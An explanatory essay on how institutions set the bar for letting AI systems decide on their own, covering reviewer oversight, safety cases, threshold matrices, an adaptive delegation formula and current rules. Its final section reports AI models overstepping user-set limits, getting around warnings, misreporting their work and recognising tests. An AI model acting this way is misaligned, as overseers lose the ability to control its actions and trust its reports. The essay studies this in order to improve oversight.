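Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It is a problem for any institution that relies on people to catch errors, because they get less practice as the system improves. If a system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99% of the time, so her record will look excellent even though she has caught no errors.

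Such a review is symbolic, because the outcome is the same as if the system had decided alone. The paid testers in Anthropic's study came close to this, catching about one dangerous command in seven, and Green's pessimism about human oversight is fair for reviewers like them.

The quiz players' results are evidence against applying it to everyone. They kept 98% of their correct answers after seeing the AIs' suggestions, and their final answers were much better than those of a randomly chosen AI. They had formed their own view first, could discuss the suggestions, and were free to reject them. The comparison with the testers is only suggestive, because the tasks and the people also differed, and neither study randomly assigned these conditions.

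Fogliato and colleagues ran a randomised test of one of these conditions, forming a view before seeing the AI's answer. They asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and had some make a prediction before seeing the AI's. They found no clear difference in accuracy. When Guo and colleagues compared each group's score with the best it could have achieved, those who predicted first did relatively better. This modestly supports asking reviewers to decide first, at least for the cases that matter most.

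Review also takes time. If a proper check of a refund takes ten minutes, a clerk who has to approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour day can check only 48 of them, or 8%. The shop would do better to choose those 48 openly, starting with the largest refunds, than to record all 600 approvals as human decisions. The clerk also needs the delivery records and the customer's complaint, because the system's summary may omit the fact it got wrong.

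Reviewers also need real power to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification and a call from a supervisor, reviewers will learn to approve. A low refusal rate then reflects working conditions more than the quality of the system. Managers can check for this by comparing refusal rates before and after making refusal easier, or by having independent reviewers judge a sample of approved cases.

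Attempts to improve how people review AI output have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, seven reported that measures such as explanations made reliance on AI more appropriate, five reported that they made it less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. An institution therefore has to test its own review process by planting known errors among live cases, as in a supervised pilot. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so the institution needs to plant more than 20 to get a reliable figure.

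The planted errors should include subtle and serious ones, and reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which errors were planted. If reviewers catch almost none of them, the system is effectively making the decisions already, and the institution should either require the evidence needed to give it that authority or change the review until it works.

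## How institutions set the bar and weigh the evidence

An institution that has tested its system, its staff and its reviewers still has to decide how good the system must be. Two institutions with identical test results can reach opposite decisions because they compare the system with different things.

### Four possible bars

Suppose the supplier improves the refund system so that its true long-run rates are 20 minor errors and one serious error per 1,000 requests. If a serious error still counts as 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 40 units per 1,000 requests.

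| Bar | What the shop requires per 1,000 requests | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Average clerk | At most 50 units of harm | Passes |
| Careful and competent clerk with time to read the file | At most 35 units | Fails |
| Best available process (clerks keep the largest refunds, the old system decides the rest) | At most 32 units | Fails |
| Fixed limit on harm | At most half a serious error | Fails |

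The average clerk is the right comparison for judging whether replacing clerks with the system would reduce harm. But that average includes tired and careless clerks, and a customer whose valid claim the system refuses may fairly object that a careful clerk would have paid it. A careful clerk's performance is harder to measure than the average, and the same problem arises in comparing Waymo with careful drivers.

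The third bar prevents the shop from choosing a system that performs better than its clerks but worse than another arrangement it could afford. This bar also rises over time, because each better process becomes the new basis for comparison.

A fixed limit can be too strict or too lax because it doesn't depend on how well people do the same work. If a shop's clerks made two serious errors per 1,000 requests, rejecting this system would leave the shop with twice as many serious errors as the system makes. Fixed limits make most sense when the institution can choose not to do the activity at all. An airline can leave an unsafe aircraft on the ground, but a hospital can't stop diagnosing patients while it looks for a method that meets its limit.

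### The case for starting early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would affect the number of road deaths. They modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In each, they compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

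The reasoning is that people keep dying at the old rate during the wait, and that a late start delays all the later benefits too, because a new kind of car takes decades to replace the existing ones.

The same calculation for refunds shows that the argument depends on how early use affects the arrival of a better system. Suppose clerks cause 5,000 units of harm a year. A system that does 10% less harm is ready now, and one that does 75% less will be ready in three years. Starting now saves 500 units a year, or 1,500 in total, before the better system arrives. But suppose the early system causes a scandal that delays the better one by a year. The shop then suffers 4,500 units in the fourth year instead of 1,250, and ends up 1,750 units worse off than if it had waited. A delay of about five and a half months would cancel the benefit. If early use speeds up improvement instead, the case for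 starting now is stronger.

Regulators also can't directly observe that a car is 10% safer than human drivers. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all. A fleet that was 75% safer would need only about 700 million. A regulator who approves cars once they are judged 10% safer is therefore relying mostly on simulation and engineering judgement, and might approve a fleet that is 10% *more* dangerous. The calculation supports a gradual release, in which the fleet grows as its record does, much more than a single decision to let everyone buy the car.

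### Reasons for a stricter bar

One objection is that software repeats its errors. Suppose a shop introduces a new returns policy, and each of its 20 clerks has a one-in-20 chance of misreading it. On average one clerk will get it wrong, and the chance that half of them do is less than one in ten million. A single system with the same chance of misreading it causes as many errors on average, but has a one-in-20 chance of getting every affected request wrong. An institution that could survive scattered mistakes but not simultaneous ones has good reason to treat these two risks differently.

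However, requiring a lower average error rate addresses this only indirectly. The shop could limit how many requests the system decides on the first day of a new policy, and check those decisions before continuing.

A better average can also leave some people worse off. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims from every group of customers. The system wrongly refuses 4% of valid claims from fluent English speakers, who make nine-tenths of the claims, and 9% from everyone else. Its overall rate is 4.5%, a 10% improvement, but less fluent customers now have valid claims refused almost twice as often as before. The shop could keep the benefit for fluent speakers by sending the other claims to clerks, if it can identify them fairly. Otherwise it has to look beyond the overall rate and decide whether fewer wrong refusals for one group justify more for the other.

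The third objection concerns accountability. A careless driver can lose a licence, and a clerk can explain a decision to the customer. If a supplier, an operator and a supervisor can each blame the others for a machine's mistake, the victim may get neither an explanation nor compensation. Raising the required accuracy would reduce the number of such victims but would not help the rest. The remedy is to name a responsible party before the system is allowed to make decisions, as several current rules try to do.

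For small, reversible decisions, these objections seem to justify limits and monitoring more than a delay. They matter more when the harm is permanent, because a refund or a software update can't restore what the victim lost.

### What the rules require

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two of the bars. The government's statement of safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without such vehicles. The quoted phrase resembles the standard British courts use to judge careless driving. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act addresses the objection about accountability by making an authorised company answerable for how the vehicle drives and by protecting the person in the driving seat from most prosecutions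 for the car's driving while it drives itself. The Act specifies no crash rate, so the evidence required depends on the safety principles and the officials who apply them.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific about the comparison. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.

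Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two competent people separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with some exceptions. It sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could build every control the article lists and still have reviewers who perform as poorly as the testers who caught one dangerous command in seven.

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every strike. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt, and the directive calls for new tests after software changes. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander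 intended, or stop or seek further instructions. Senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive describes the kinds of evidence more fully than the two laws do, but like them, it lets officials decide what failure rate is acceptable.

The American Medical Association published its framework for AI agents with clinical functions on 13 October 2026. Kallur, in a summary for the National Law Review, quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework has four parts:

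- *Function*: what the AI does, for which patients and in what setting.
- *Evidence and risk*: how well it performs, whether patients benefit, how uncertain the results are and what happens if it fails. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the review.
- *Authority and oversight*: what the AI may do, and what supervision it needs from people or the institution.
- *Accountability*: who answers for the outcome, based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm.

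Providers should revisit the second and third parts often. This framework allows a system to earn or lose authority, whereas the Association's chief executive has insisted that physicians "have to be in the loop".

| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, though the authorisation scheme depends on further rules | No crash rate |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet | No error rate, but two people for some biometric matches |
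| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, inside the US Defense Department | No failure rate |
| AMA framework | No | None in Kallur's summary |

Some individual products have numerical bars. The IDx-DR trial, for example, had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. A general law could hardly set one figure for cancer screening, essay marking and missiles. But if it uses a word such as "appropriate", whoever applies the law must make the hardest choice, which is where to set the bar. An institution should therefore write down its own figure before it sees the results, as researchers do with a non-inferiority margin.

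### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect the two. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways, nuclear plants and military equipment.

A shop could write a short one for this claim: *the system may decide refunds of up to $100 on domestic orders without prior approval, because it will do no more harm than the clerks.*

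| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $100 | A line-by-line check of the payment code | Every payment goes through that code |
| The system's decisions do no more harm than the clerks' | Both decided the same 3,000 past requests, and the confidence bound on the difference in harm favours the system | Future requests will resemble past ones |
| Other requests go to a clerk | The system escalated all 300 out-of-scope requests that the shop planted, so it probably misses fewer than 1% | The planted requests resemble real ones |
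| The shop finds and reverses wrongful refusals | Clerks recheck a daily sample and contact the customers | The sample is large enough to reveal a new fault quickly |

Now suppose a fraudster discovers wording that gets false claims paid and posts it online. Over a weekend, 500 people claim $90 each, and the shop loses $45,000. No payment exceeded $100, and the test results were accurate. But past requests contained no organised fraud, because nobody had a reason to try it while clerks were deciding. The assumption in the second row is therefore false, so the main claim fails.

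A daily limit would repair the argument, but testing another 3,000 old requests would not. If the system can pay out only $2,000 a day without a clerk's review, the loss over that weekend is at most $4,000, whatever the fraudster writes. The shop can then decide whether it could afford that loss, without predicting fraud it has never seen.

*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) separates three kinds of doubt that can defeat a safety case: doubts about a claim, about its evidence, and about the step from the evidence to the claim. A $150 payment in the log would disprove the claim in the first row. Learning that the senior employees had seen the system's answers before judging them would weaken the evidence in the second row, even if the claim were true. The fraud casts doubt on the step from sound evidence about the past to a claim about the future. Managers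 would benefit from searching for all three kinds of doubt before launch.

A conclusion that depends on several well-supported claims can also be less certain than any one of them. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the four supporting claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

A safety case doesn't guarantee honest thinking. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its preparation had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The people who want a system approved usually write its safety case, so someone with no stake in approval should be paid to look for reasons to doubt it.

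### A matrix with thresholds

A safety case is a lot of work for a minor feature. Covidence, which makes software for systematic reviews (studies that collect and combine all the research on a question), uses a simpler method. Its *Beyond evaluation* describes a matrix that sets how well a model must perform, based on two judgements. The first is the worst effect an error could have on the review's conclusions: none, moderate or catastrophic. The second is how much control the reviewer keeps. The reviewer may make every decision, accept or reject the AI's suggestions, or audit decisions the AI has already made.

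| | Suggests who sponsored a study | Excludes studies from a review |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence of an error | Moderate | Catastrophic |
| Person's role | Accepts or rejects each suggestion | Audits exclusions afterwards |
| Minimum required | 80–85% precision and recall | 98% recall |
| Result | 92.2% precision, 100% recall | 98.6% recall on average, 65.7% in the worst review |
| Decision | Launched | Withheld |

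Precision is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and recall is the share of correct items it finds. The test of the sponsorship feature used 107 studies. The lower end of the 95% interval for precision was 88.6%, so the feature passed even after allowing for chance.

The exclusion feature's average also passed the 98% threshold, but Covidence withheld the feature because its performance varied so much between reviews. In a review with 35 relevant studies, a recall of 65.7% would miss 12 of them, which could change the conclusion. Withholding the feature was sensible, but a reader who knew only the threshold would have expected Covidence to release it. The matrix would be more reliable with a second threshold, either for the worst review or for the share of reviews that fall below some level.

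This matrix improves on the *HAIF* grades, which had no numbers, though its numbers still depend on judgement. Covidence took the threshold for sponsorship from published standards, but the 98% came from a survey of its own users. The company also classifies the errors, tests the models and sells the product. It does publish the thresholds and results, so outsiders can challenge them.

### Changing authority by formula

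Covidence's method gives a decision at one moment. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that adjusts authority after each new piece of evidence. It combines the AI's recommendation with that of an established, independently checked process:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into stocks, the established process recommends 50%, and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the fund puts 62% into stocks.

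The rule first uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about hidden conditions, such as whether a market is calm or heading for a crash. It then calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

$$\text{BaR} = H(1+D)\,C$$

*H* measures how uncertain the beliefs are, from 0 to 1, *D* measures how sharply they have just changed, and *C* is the expected loss. The rule sets $\alpha$ to the value that best balances the AI's expected benefit over the long run against several penalties, including Belief-at-Risk multiplied by $\alpha$. A more cautious institution can give that penalty more weight.

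A simplified version that ignores the future shows the effect. Let *g* be the benefit of following the AI completely, $\lambda$ the weight on Belief-at-Risk, and $k\alpha^2$ the cost of departing from the established process. The best share, as long as it lies between 0 and 1, is

$$\alpha = \frac{g - \lambda\,\text{BaR}}{2k}$$

Suppose *g* is 6, $\lambda$ is 1 and *k* is 5, and a crash would mean a loss of 10 units. When the chance of a crash is 10%, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.47 and the AI gets 55% of the authority. If new evidence raises the chance to 40%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 5.1 and the AI's share falls to 9%.

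Oddly, Belief-at-Risk falls to zero as a crash becomes certain, because *H* does. At a steady 99% chance of a crash, the measure is about 0.8, much lower than at 40%. The other terms in the rule would then have to restrain the AI. Dixon notes that an institution could substitute another risk measure, and it probably should.

All the tests are simulations, apart from a replay of historical market data with stored AI outputs, which Dixon altered to imitate better and worse systems. Nobody has let the rule govern a live AI system in these tests. Over 500 simulated runs of each scenario, average annual growth was:

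| Simulated AI | Established process | AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Works, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule limits losses when the AI fails but gives up gains when the AI does well. When the AI failed partway through, the worst fall in the fund's value averaged 12.5% under the rule, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. With a perfect AI, the rule captured only a third of the available gain. In the historical replay, the most reliable AI earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 1.56 alone and only 0.39 under the rule. In another replay test, Dixon improved the AI's evidence step by step. The rule raised the AI's authority from 26% to 76%, as intended, but the fund's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero. The rule may not fail elsewhere, but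 this test shows that it can shift authority as intended without improving results.

Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones. The rule ranked first overall, mainly because of its score on a measure that penalises risky delegation, which is close to what it was built to optimise. On investment performance alone, it tied with a rule that used only a confidence threshold. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule scored slightly higher and was easier to explain.

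Other institutions would have to adapt the idea. A fund can follow an AI's recommendation 40% of the way, but a shop that pays 40% of a valid claim has made the wrong decision. The shop would have to vary the share of requests the AI decides instead. A fund can also use market prices to check how a recommendation turned out even if nobody followed it, whereas a court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Without those outcomes, an institution can't use a formula to determine whether the AI has earned more authority.

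Under Dixon's rule, an AI gains no authority just by reporting more confidence if the evidence and the recommendation stay the same. This principle carries over easily to a refund desk, which should adopt it because most of the customer-service agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were severely overconfident.

### A more capable model held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits its users set. It could carry on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it didn't accurately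 disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting to the user.

These failures matter more in a capable agent because it is more likely to succeed when it tries to go beyond its task. If it then gives a false report, the user loses the chance to notice. The same training can also make an agent both more capable and more likely to overstep. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. An agent that asks permission at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, and Jain acknowledged that the balance is difficult.

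The case also shows how quickly evidence about one version can go out of date. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a new test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test had 100 independent cases, that result would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3%. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An institution that had trusted the next version because of that result would have been wrong.

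OpenAI didn't hold back the whole series. It released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which failed 4.3% of a safety stress test for computer use, compared with 17.4% for the previous Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. The new Sol also tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. It was clearly better than the model it replaced, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor on scope and reporting, so OpenAI may have judged each model partly against its predecessor. That is a workable way to keep models from getting worse, but a rate well below 64.4% can still be far too high for a system that acts alone.

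On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new requirements, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The process resembles Utah's phases, except that OpenAI sets the bar, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has passed.

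The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers and users intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results on the other tests less reassuring.

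OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was that it reported its work poorly. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI lowered its bar, because the new model could report its work much better than 6.1 did and still be somewhat worse at it than GPT-6 Astra. To find out, outsiders would need all three models' results on the same test and the threshold OpenAI applied. Until then, a company that wants to let GPT-6.2 Astra act alone should check the agent's reports against the system's own logs, since the agent may not mention what went wrong.
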